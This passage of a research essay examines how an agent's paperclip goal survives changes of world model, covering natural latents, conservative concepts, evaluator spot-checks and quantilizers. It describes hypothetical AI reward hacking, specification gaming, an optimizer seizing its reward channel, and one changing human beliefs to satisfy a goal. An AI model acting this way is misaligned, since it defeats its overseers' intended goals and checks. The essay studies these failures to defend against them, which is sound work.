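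Other processes may produce the same signal. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 per cent of the correlation and a different pattern, the acorn, accounts for the rest. If the scientists require an explanation to cover 99.9 per cent, one that omits acorns is good enough. That explanation doesn't cover a signal that came from an acorn, so the method flags the signal as possibly not from a glider.

The method also wrongly marks some real gliders. The explanation covers only gliders that formed by chance at the start, not those emitted later by a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing them. ARC hopes to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which would be the glider in flight, wherever it came from. ARC is unsure whether this will work because it has not yet defined "explanation" precisely enough.

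ARC's verdicts on strawberries show what sort of concept this method would find. The method looks for the normal cause of the usual strawberry observations, such as colour, seeds and flavour. A berry that a robot picks from a field counts as a strawberry. An atom-for-atom replica doesn't, because its properties occur together due to a copying machine rather than the normal cause. Nor does a berry from a plant grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome. ARC first thought that excluding the replica was a bug, but later decided it was right.

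Membership therefore depends on history, as it does for Elder's copied kinds, even though a strawberry is not an artifact in the usual sense. ARC doesn't apply the method to paperclips, but some verdicts seem to follow. The accidental clip, item D, would fail because its shape and grip have an abnormal origin. The microscopic wire, item B, would fail if holding paper was among the observations. An excellent clip from a new manufacturing process might also fail. Rejecting it would be a sensible precaution against fakes, but it would make the method unreliable for classifying inventions.

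The wider problem of getting an AI to report what it knows remains open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that, even if every evaluation during training is correct, a training strategy can't be certain to produce an honest agent unless it favours some robustly capable agents over others. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent share a language in which each question refers unambiguously to a variable. The paper offers no solution for an agent whose world model contains nothing corresponding to that variable.

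### What a paperclip adds to the problem

To keep a goal about diamond when its world model changes, an agent only has to translate "carbon" and "bond". What it has to translate for a goal about paperclips depends on which theory of artifacts is correct. The table lists what the agent would have to locate in a model that describes the world as atoms. Apart from Yudkowsky's definition of diamond, the entries are inferences from the accounts discussed earlier.

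| Goal term | What the agent must find among the atoms | Where it must look |
|---|---|---|
| diamond | six-proton nuclei bonded to four others | the object |
| paperclip, by shape | a double loop of solid material | the object |
| paperclip, by capacity | a gap and springiness suited to a sheet of paper | the object and a typical sheet |
| paperclip, by copying history | earlier clips, their success and the copying process | the past |
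| paperclip, by maker's intention | a maker, the maker's concept and earlier makers' concepts | minds, present and past |

Plastic and steel clips share hardly any atomic structure, so even the rule based on capacity has to cover many different arrangements. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Pärnpuu (2016) discusses it alongside the ontology identification problem in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.

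The rules based on history and intention require more translation, since they use terms such as "maker", "concept" and "because it worked". An error in translating any of these terms moves the boundary of "paperclip". For example, an agent might translate "maker" as any process that shapes steel and then accept D, since a falling girder can shape steel.

However, the contrast doesn't exactly match the distinction between substances and artifacts. Many jewellery buyers distinguish mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, and an agent that had to satisfy them would also need to trace each stone's history. Diamond is the easier goal largely because Yudkowsky chose a definition that ignores where the atoms came from.

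### If there are no paperclips

Metaphysics has a real example of a new account of the world that leaves out the object of a goal. The philosophers Peter van Inwagen and Trenton Merricks deny that artifacts exist. *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk* (Sider, 1993) describes van Inwagen's position that several things compose a further object only if their activity constitutes a life. On this view, trees and people exist, but tables and paperclips do not.

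Noonan's *The Challenge to Nihilism* sets out van Inwagen's argument. If tables existed, people would have to make them by joining smaller things. But if contact were enough to create a new object, two people would create one by shaking hands. If fastening were enough, someone could create one by gluing hamsters together. Van Inwagen finds these results absurd and concludes that no way of joining things could produce a table. Noonan notes that one can resist the argument by accepting that the glued hamsters do compose something.

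Merricks holds that an object exists only if it causes something that its parts don't. When a baseball breaks a window, its particles cause all of the damage, so he sees no reason to believe in the baseball as well. In *Replies* (2003), he accepts that there are no helium atoms either. The same argument presumably applies to carbon atoms, so restating a goal in terms of atoms doesn't protect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Evnine accepts artifacts but rejects inanimate natural objects, so in his view the paperclip exists but the diamond in the ground doesn't.

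Where others say there is a paperclip, Van Inwagen and Merricks say there are only particles arranged clipwise, but they don't think ordinary people are badly mistaken. Merricks remarks that for a curator "microparts arranged sculpturewise are just as good as sculptures", and particles arranged clipwise likewise hold pages together. Van Inwagen compares everyday talk of tables to saying that the sun has moved behind the elms, which can express a truth even if the sun doesn't move. Someone who wanted paperclips for an office can accept that these are particles arranged clipwise without giving anything up.

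An optimizer might not be able to, though none of these philosophers discusses one. Suppose its utility function counts only paperclips that strictly exist. If the optimizer became certain that van Inwagen was right, every outcome would score zero and it would have no reason to do anything. If it left a 10 per cent chance that he was wrong, the expected score of each plan would fall to a tenth, but the ranking of plans would stay the same and the optimizer would go on making steel clips. AIXI-atomic behaves strangely because its surviving hypothesis describes a different outside world, whereas van Inwagen and his opponents agree about where every particle is.

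Organisms are an exception, because van Inwagen believes they exist. A clip-shaped organism that grips paper would exist whether or not he is right, while a steel clip has only a 10 per cent chance of existing. If the agent's rule accepts such organisms, the agent would switch to making them unless each one took more than ten times the resources of a steel clip.

The paraphrase can also change the goal by changing what the agent counts. A one-gram steel clip contains about 10²² atoms. If the agent counts particles arranged clipwise, a gram of steel earns the same score whether it forms one ordinary clip or a billion microscopic ones, so the agent loses its original incentive to make B. To preserve the old goal, it must count groups of particles. In *Saving the Ship*, Biro (2017) makes a similar point against van Inwagen, that the ship is not a hundred things, although the hundred planks arranged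 shipwise are. Biro argues that a paraphrase referring to the planks fails to capture some truths about the ship, while one referring to their arrangement commits us to the ship's existence after all.

Counting regions of space would avoid this difficulty, and van Inwagen defines his terms by regions. According to Noonan, particles are arranged chairwise if they fill a region that believers in chairs take to contain a chair, and meet certain other conditions. The boundary then depends on what believers would say. Noonan acknowledges that we still need to explain which features of the particles prompt the belief. For paperclips, that is the original question of whether outline, grip or history matters. An agent that took the definition literally might also find it easier to change what people believe than to make paperclips.

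Korman (2023) distinguishes denying that ordinary objects exist from the weaker view that they exist but are not ultimate. Physics supports the weaker view for both carbon atoms and paperclips. AIXI-atomic goes wrong because its goal counts only carbon that is ultimate, and rescuing the goal would mean dropping that requirement.

Amie Thomasson rejects the case against ordinary objects. According to *Ordinary Objects* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that terms come with application conditions, which determine whether they refer to anything. If someone names a shape in the water "Orky", meaning to name an animal, and the shape is seaweed, the name refers to nothing. To find out whether there are paperclips, one works out what the term requires and checks whether anything meets those requirements. If particles are arranged in the required way, it follows that there are paperclips,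 whatever else physicists find. Thomasson thinks that van Inwagen's question about when things compose "something" has no answer, because it doesn't specify a category of thing. She replies to Merricks that a baseball and its particles are not independent causes, so the fact that the particles broke the window doesn't rule out that the baseball broke it.

The reviewer objects that her reply leads to an infinite regress, because if every term needs a broader category to fix what it refers to, the terms for those categories need broader ones too. Symonds (2023), in *Thomasson's defence of easy arguments*, contends that her argument fails to show that terms for kinds of things have application conditions at all. Even if these critics are right, designers could still state a goal by application conditions, because they can choose the conditions themselves and do not need every ordinary word to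 have them already. The agent could then check those conditions in any model able to express them, whether or not clips were fundamental in it.

But the conditions would have to be much more detailed than those Thomasson uses against van Inwagen, which mainly establish a broad category such as animal or artifact. Her account of artifact kinds also requires a suitable maker, so an agent that adopted it would have to identify makers and their concepts in its new model before it could count any clips.

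## When a concept is guaranteed to carry over to another world model

Before an agent looks for makers or clips in a new world model, it needs reason to think the model represents them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that the model must represent certain concepts. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice and Bob could be a person and an AI, or the same agent before and after an ontological crisis.

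### Two conditions and a theorem

Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that both agents can observe, such as two batches of coin flips. Alice's model also contains a latent variable Λ, which she doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what she sees. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
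- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, then flips the chosen coin in two batches of 100. Given the coin, the two batches are independent, so the coin's identity meets the mediation condition exactly. Either batch also identifies the coin almost perfectly, reducing the uncertainty about which coin it is from one bit to less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. If each batch were a single flip, 0.88 bits would remain, and the coin's identity would not be a natural latent.

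Suppose Bob assigns the same probabilities to the flips as Alice, and has some latent variable that meets the mediation condition. By the theorem, Bob's latent then determines Alice's natural latent. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice attributes a series of numbers to a biased die, and Bob models them with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activity in the network that accounts for everything the first hundred numbers have in common with the next hundred, that activity must encode the die's bias.

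The two-coin example shows why. If Bob's latent didn't determine which coin it was, both coins would still be possible for some value of that latent. The two batches are independent given that value, so they would sometimes indicate different coins. But this can't happen, because both batches come from the same coin and, in the exact case, each reveals with certainty which coin it is. Bob's latent must therefore determine the coin.

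Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because knowing X₁ leaves nothing to explain about how it relates to X₂. In that case, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. By the same reasoning, X₂ alone must also determine Alice's latent, which gives the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is also natural, each agent's latent determines the other's.

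The converse also shows how weak the guarantee can be in practice. A model that stores the first hundred flips determines which coin it was, but it has no variable for the coin, so someone would have to calculate the answer from the flips. The theorem establishes that a translation exists, but the translation could be long or hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

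### How much error the theorem tolerates

Most concepts will meet the conditions only approximately. Let M be Bob's latent, let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once M is given, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ that either observation leaves, all in bits. Then the uncertainty about Λ that remains given M is limited by

H(Λ | M) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem with a few inequalities about entropy. A similar argument in words goes as follows. Someone who knows M and then sees X₁ has at most ε_red of uncertainty left about Λ. Without X₁, their uncertainty is larger by whatever X₁ added about Λ. Since X₂ also reveals Λ to within ε_red, all but at most ε_red of what X₁ added is information it shares with X₂, and given M they share at most ε_med. Adding the three terms, ε_red twice and ε_med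 once, gives the limit.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match unless the bias is close to one half. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The two batches are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact, and the formula implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. This limit is loose, since a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

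*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* notes that low remaining entropy may not mean that some function gives the right value with high probability. For a discrete variable it does, because a standard inequality limits the best guess's probability of error to half the remaining entropy in bits. With 0.12 bits remaining, Bob's best guess about Alice's latent would be wrong at most 6 per cent of the time.

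The theorem's error is an average over the distribution that the agents share. That matters a great deal if one of them is an optimizer, though this is an inference, since Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss search. Suppose Alice's and Bob's yes-or-no concepts of a paperclip match perfectly except on one object in a million, where they are unrelated. This mismatch adds only about 0.00002 bits to the error. Two agents could therefore satisfy a very strict version of the theorem and still disagree completely about B, the microscopic wire. A search through ten million candidates would almost certainly find an object where their concepts are unrelated.

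### The design of a mass-produced clip

The theorem is usually applied to quantities such as the temperature of a gas, which any sizeable portion of the gas reveals. Applying it to artifacts is again an inference. In two crates of clips from the same factory, the small variations in how each wire was cut and bent are independent given the design, and either crate reveals the design. If clip lengths vary around the intended length with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres, the average of 100 clips is typically within about 0.05 millimetres of it. So the design looks like a natural latent, at least to that precision. An agent that describes the crates in terms of atoms, but predicts them equally well and explains what they have in common, must encode the design somewhere.

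The result depends on how the clips are divided. Wentworth and Lorell's limit on the error grows with the number of separate observations, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. Crates are better than single clips for the same reason. The source of the crates also matters. If both contain clips from one spool of greenish steel, they share a colour as well as a design, and a latent that omits the colour doesn't explain everything they have in common. Crates from different manufacturers may share only the double loop. Different pairs of crates therefore support broader or narrower concepts, and the theorem applies to each concept but doesn't determine which one is "paperclip".

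Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers concepts at several levels of generality. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, arranged in two groups. A model with a variable for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each group is better organized than one that predicts each point from all the earlier ones. Condensation scores a model by how closely it matches each variable to only the observations that variable influences. Two models with perfect scores share concepts in the sense that a variable in one is a function of the corresponding variable in the other and the broader variables above that corresponding variable. By analogy, each cluster is a clip design, and the group is what several designs have in common.

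A perfect score requires a single example to reveal every variable above it, as one clip might reveal both its own design and the general pattern. When scores are imperfect, information about one concept can be mixed with information about its neighbours, and Eisenstat's more general theorem allows for this by comparing larger sets of variables. This is a reasonable way to prove that whole models agree, but the guarantee is weakest for disputes about boundaries, where it would be most useful, because these are usually between neighbouring concepts, such as paperclips and binder clips.

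Natural latents and Elder's copied kinds are both meant to account for features that occur together in many objects. Mediation gives "account for" a precise meaning. But Elder requires an actual history of copying, while a natural latent can be any variable that carries the shared information. If two cultures independently invented the same clip, Elder could count two kinds, but we would find only one design in the crates.

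A natural latent also describes what some objects have in common without specifying which other objects belong with them. A membership rule could accept anything that the usual process might plausibly have produced from the design. This rule would exclude B, which is far too small, and C, the magnetic holder. It would accept D, the accidental clip, if nothing in the wire distinguishes it from an ordinary one. But someone has to choose what counts as plausible. A clip two millimetres too short is four standard deviations from the design length, yet most people would still call it a paperclip.

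*Why Care About Natural Latents?* is similarly cautious, suggesting that everyday concepts such as cars and trees rest on natural latents, but in more complicated structures that involve several latents and different conditions. If so, the agreement theorem for a single latent is only part of an account of "paperclip".

### Whether function and intention leave a trace

The design can be recovered from the clips because it affects their shape, but a function or a maker's intention may not be recoverable. Suppose one factory copies the clips that hold paper well and another copies the clips that a camera counts, and both end up making clips identical to A. If a crate is equally likely to come from either factory, its contents leave the full one bit of uncertainty about why the clips exist, so redundancy fails completely. Bob can explain everything the crates have in common by the design alone,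 so his model need not contain any information about function.

Normally the objects are more informative. If 99 of every 100 crates of working clips come from makers who wanted to hold paper, seeing a crate leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the maker's aim. Kelemen and Carey's participants presumably relied on regularities like this when they inferred an object's purpose from its form. A functional or intentional concept could therefore be redundant enough for the theorem to apply approximately. But this depends on who makes the clips. Even with no change in the clips themselves, the uncertainty would return to one bit if optimizers that respond to a camera came to produce half of all working clips.

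One remedy is to widen the observations. Let X₁ be everything that happens in one office and X₂ everything that happens in another. In both, people clip loose pages together, remove the clips, and order more when they run out. An observer could learn what clips are for from either office alone, so an agent that predicts and explains what the two offices have in common has to represent their function. The philosophers who tie artifacts to use and shared practice would probably welcome this result. It offers less protection against a maximizer that converts the offices into factories, because nobody would then be using clips in a way that reveals their function.

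### When the optimizer changes the distribution

The theorem concerns a single distribution of observations, but an agent that acts on a large scale changes what there is to observe. Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, calls this a blind spot in some discussions of natural abstractions. He argues that deciding whether a new technology is good requires judging the future world in which people have deployed it, and that world may have different natural abstractions from ours. To be safe to build into an agent, a concept would need to be sharp "in any possible future world that the AGI could choose to bring about". Byrnes doesn't think the search for such concepts is obviously doomed, but he knows of none that are also both safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting society against other dangerous AIs.

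His objection is easy to reproduce with clips. Let X₁ be whether an object has a clip's outline and X₂ whether it grips paper. Half the objects in a drawer are ordinary clips, which have both properties, and half are pencils, which have neither. Either observation is enough to tell whether an object is a paperclip, and given that fact, X₁ and X₂ are independent. "Paperclip" is therefore an exact natural latent. An optimizer then adds copies of B until they make up half the objects in the drawer.

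| Objects | Share before | Share after | Clip outline | Grips paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary clips | 50% | 25% | yes | yes |
| pencils | 50% | 25% | no | no |
| microscopic wires | 0% | 50% | yes | no |

Knowing either the outline or the grip now leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about the other. No exact natural latent remains. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if either observation alone determines some shared fact, and the two observations are independent given that fact. The new drawer has no such fact, because objects with a clip's outline sometimes grip and sometimes don't.

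Alice and Bob may still make identical predictions about this drawer, so the assumption of shared predictions can still hold. But they now have two features to represent instead of one, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a goal about paperclips should follow. Byrnes makes a similar point about concepts people might want an AI to value, such as human flourishing or corrigibility (roughly, staying helpful and open to correction). An agent may find an action that fits some connotations of such a concept well and others badly. His example for corrigibility is persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up the faith.

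Byrnes says he raised the objection with Wentworth in 2022, but they talked past each other and did not resolve it. The comments on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* contain a partial reply. A reader worried that an AI can learn from things that people can't observe, and the answer was that the agents need to agree only about some parts of the world. They can have learned from different sources and predict other parts differently. This makes the theorem apply more widely, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, because the clips themselves are the part of the world that changes.

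An agent could also keep using the latent it found in the old drawer. What the optimizer makes later can't change the statistics of clips that already exist, so the agent and the people who instructed it would still agree about what those clips have in common. But they could still disagree about which new objects count as clips, which matters because almost everything a maximizer makes is new.

A reader of Byrnes's essay also replies that an AI might extend human concepts to new cases much as people do. Models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions that come from their training. In a footnote, Byrnes responds to similar evidence by arguing that strange futuristic scenarios are not really unfamiliar to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly unfamiliar case, in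 his view, would have to be as new to the model as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. By that standard, B is a poor test of a language model, since people have been writing about microscopic paperclips for years. A model that rejects B may have learned the answer from those discussions, and could still accept an easier-to-make substitute that nobody has thought of.

### Whether different networks learn similar concepts

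The theorem applies only where natural latents exist. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the further empirical claim that the world contains many of them, and that most minds will therefore arrive at much the same basic concepts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why minds would use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two observations have in common, so it suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that a system can recover from either observation alone, so it is useful when the system can't rely on any particular input.

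They cite several kinds of evidence that concepts do converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things a word might mean. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret. Engineers can graft parts of one network onto another or merge two networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that modern networks largely share internal representations. The evidence from merging is weaker than it looks, because engineers usually merge models fine-tuned from the same original. Most of the other networks learned from photographs and text that people produced, so their similarity may reflect this common source rather than the structure of the world.

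Common data is not the only possible cause of convergence. Ziyin and Chuang prove a result about deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. When two such networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, they come to represent their inputs in the same way, apart from a rotation, even if they differ in size and learn from different data. But the proof doesn't straightforwardly support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the solutions that minimize the networks' error lack this similarity, so it depends on the training method as well as the problem. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways in which the similarity can break down, and practical networks are not linear.

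Even where networks converge, they may not converge on the human concept. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs of weightlifters could both treat an arm as part of a dumbbell, because a concept that combines the two would summarize those photographs well. Networks with similar overall representations could also draw different boundaries, since they could arrange objects almost identically but set different thresholds for what counts as a paperclip.

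### Why chairs may stay familiar when physics does not

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo gives reasons to expect an advanced AI to think in unfamiliar terms. There may be many ways to divide up reality, human concepts may not be the most useful ones, and the world may be very different from our picture of it. New concepts take computation to develop and use, but this matters less as systems become more capable. Del Rivo then argues that the risk of an AI learning alien concepts depends on the type of concept, so some concepts may be more likely than others to converge.

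Concepts of perceptible things, such as tables, chairs and dogs, are the most likely to remain human-like. Del Rivo claims that a system that can already pick out dogs reliably is unlikely to replace its concept with a stranger one as it improves, not that every system will learn the concept in the first place. There may be no better way to predict what people call a dog than to use the features people use. Theoretical concepts, by contrast, keep being replaced by better ones. Our concepts of fundamental physics are different from those of the ancient Greeks, though our concept of a dog is much the same.

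This reverses the earlier contrast between paperclips and diamonds. Yudkowsky's diamond is easier to define than a paperclip, but its definition uses terms from physics, which an advanced agent is likely to revise. A paperclip resembles the tables and chairs that Del Rivo expects to survive. A concept with a vague boundary may persist through changes in physical theory because it never depended on that theory, while a precise one may need translation after every change.

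There are two reasons to doubt that the argument guarantees that the concept of a paperclip will carry over. First, it assumes that the system is trying to predict how people classify things. A paperclip maximizer may do that well and still pursue something else, because its goal can use a different concept from the one it uses to understand human speech. Second, the argument assumes that the system already picks out the right objects robustly, but whether a learned concept does this is the point in dispute. Del Rivo admits that we are "very much in the dark" about what it would mean for an agent's world model to pick out paperclips at all.

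Del Rivo's third type is specialized concepts, which people invent for a particular activity, such as "chess pawn". Any piece of wood can be a pawn if the players treat it as one, and nobody would have a reason to form the concept without the game. Del Rivo thinks different minds are under much less pressure to converge on such concepts. A paperclip belongs with chairs and dogs if it is just a wire of a certain shape and size. It is closer to a pawn on theories that define it by its maker's intention or by how people ought to treat it, and an agent with no use for loose sheets of paper would then have little reason to keep the concept.

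## Ways to hold the boundary: limiting the search, freezing or revising the concept

If an agent's concept of a paperclip differs from ours only on unusual objects, the difference does no harm until the agent makes some of those objects. Designers can try to keep the agent from making them by narrowing its concept or by limiting how hard it searches.

### A narrow concept of a burrito

A narrow concept accepts little beyond the examples that people have approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the idea with a teacher who has a set of numbers in mind. The teacher confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the set and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. Several rules fit these answers.

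| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| all odd numbers | infinitely many |
| odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A learner that chooses the simplest rule will settle on "all odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, while one that chooses the narrowest rule will never accept a new number. Arbital recommends a compromise, such as one of the two middle rules. The choice between those two is less clear, because the rule about primes excludes only two more numbers, 9 and 15, and seven answers are weak evidence that the teacher was thinking of primes.

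Arbital's practical example is an AI that must make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them may allow botulinum toxin, because no example rules it out. The teacher could add a burrito containing the toxin, labeled "no", but the AI might then use ricin and, once taught about ricin, radioactive iodine. A narrow rule excludes all of these because none of the five good burritos contained them, so nobody has to think of every poison in advance. The rule still has to allow a sixth burrito that isn't molecularly identical to the others. It must also apply to burritos themselves, not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

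The same preference could apply to plans. A conservative planner would make the burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building a nanomachine to assemble it. If the unusual plan were much better in other ways, the AI could flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it.

A heavy penalty on false positives, perhaps a hundred times the penalty on false negatives, wouldn't teach an ordinary classifier to reject poisoned burritos if the training data contain none. Readers of the article asked whether such a penalty could already do the job, but accepting poisoned burritos produces no false positives in training, so there is nothing to penalize. The learner needs some other basis for rejecting things that nobody has labelled.

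Arbital doesn't discuss paperclips here, but a narrow concept learned from office clips would presumably exclude B, the microscopic wire, which is far smaller than any of the examples. It would also exclude C, the magnetic holder, and perhaps the first plastic clip.

A strong search may find loopholes in a narrow concept too, as Arbital warns. Suppose a rule measures ten independent features of a clip, such as length and wire thickness, and for each feature accepts the middle 90 per cent of ordinary clips. A search for the cheapest acceptable clip will push all ten features to their cheapest accepted values. Only about one ordinary clip in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰) is that cheap in every respect, so the rule accepts something unlike any clip anyone has handled. Arbital suggests also treating an object as exceptional if it is the only acceptable one with some special property that the search is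 looking for. But everything the agent plans to make has the special property of being planned by the agent, and Arbital leaves this problem open.

### A test that somebody can run

In a reply to the burrito problem, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, designers give the AI examples and hope it extends "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which he wrote that he felt "hopeless" about. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever a certain evaluation process would accept, given enough time, and people can run that process. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about what the process would accept. If it can learn which burritos are definitely acceptable, it can earn a high reward by making only those, so its designers don't need to build in a narrow concept.

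Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build such an evaluator, because the AI might seize control of the reward channel or use a poison that the evaluator's builders didn't know about. Christiano thought this depended on whether the judge must be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the AI it judges, and he thought the second was more likely. If the judge checks only 1 per cent of burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the AI used to make it, and total computation rises by only half. He still regarded finding a strategy that lets the judge win as the biggest open problem for his approach.

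Checking 1 per cent of cases is reasonable during training, when the aim is to shape the AI's behaviour. It offers little protection against a single disastrous burrito, which has a 99 per cent chance of going unchecked. Even if 100 burritos were poisoned, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of them was checked. Paperclips are a better case for Christiano's approach, because a bad one does little damage and anyone can test one on a few sheets of paper.

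### Sampling from the top of the base distribution

A quantilizer limits the search instead of the concept. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

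Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling it to a total of 1 multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and no action has negative harm, it follows that

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. If human managers of a clip factory cause a serious accident once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

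This bound may permit everything one wanted to avoid. In the earlier clip factory example, look-alikes scored slightly higher than real clips, so their share grows as q shrinks.

| q | Real clips | Look-alikes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| 0.21 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer makes only look-alikes. The bound still holds, because 100 times 1 per cent is 100 per cent. At q = 0.21, the quantilizer beats the best results from best-of-n selection and a KL penalty in the same factory, but a designer would need to know what share of the base distribution was good to choose that value.

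The bound applies to a single choice. Over 10,000 decisions, the probability that the factory's quantilizer causes at least one accident could be as high as 63 per cent. In a ten-step plan, an agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.01 can make a harmful sequence 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but requires a base distribution over whole plans. According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the base distribution.

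A quantilizer is supposed to be unlikely to hand its task to a maximizer, because people rarely do that. This protection weakens as people delegate more of their work to systems that optimize.

The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the assumption that harm is never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines cases in which human behaviour has benefits as well as costs that the score leaves out. Suppose that 99 per cent of what human clip-makers do has a hidden benefit of 1, and the other 1 per cent has a hidden cost of 99. These cancel on average, so the base distribution looks harmless. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might select exactly the harmful 1 per cent and lose 99 each time. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

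Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score depended on how far it leaned. An agent that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring human attempts, beat the maximizing agents on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also hopped substantially better than an agent that imitated every attempt. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent at driving a car out of a valley and at playing pinball, even though pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. A lack of data may partly explain the worse results, since the top 1 per cent of attempts numbered 38 in the hopping task but only nine in the driving task and four in pinball. In a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent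 of risk-averse AI still calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

Milder versions of the idea are in current use. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that robot models increasingly select actions with overestimated scores as the number of candidates grows. One remedy it tests is choosing at random among several high-scoring actions, so that no single overestimate decides the outcome. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly proposes hedging between the proxy score and the base distribution.

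Limiting the search may sacrifice little reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a setting in which the true reward of outputs follows a normal distribution. Even with a perfect scorer, picking the best of N outputs then raises the average reward by at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The exact average gain is 2.5 standard deviations for N = 100 and 3.9 for N = 10,000, so searching a hundred times as many outputs adds less than 1.5 standard deviations.

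### A penalty that grows faster

A distance penalty, like the KL penalty described earlier, allows any action the base distribution contains but penalizes unusual ones more heavily. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask how large the penalty must be. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them never arrive.

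Let r be the correlation, and let G_true and G_proxy be the policy's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r) · (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where χ² = Σ p(x)²/p₀(x) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the new distribution p and the base distribution p₀. A policy that maximizes the right-hand side can be sure of not doing worse than the base policy, provided r is known.

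Chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio of new to old probabilities, while KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared penalizes large increases in probability far more. The earlier policy that exploited heavy-tailed errors has a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000.

In the clip factory, the correlation r between score and being a real clip is about 0.97. Maximizing the right-hand side gives 94 per cent real clips and 6 per cent look-alikes, and the formula guarantees at least 80 per cent real clips. The rule achieves this without knowing which objects the scorer overrates, but somebody has to estimate r from labelled objects. A sample of 100 objects from the base distribution has a 37 per cent chance of containing no look-alikes. If it contains none, the scores match the labels perfectly, so r appears to be 1, the penalty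 disappears, and the policy makes only look-alikes.

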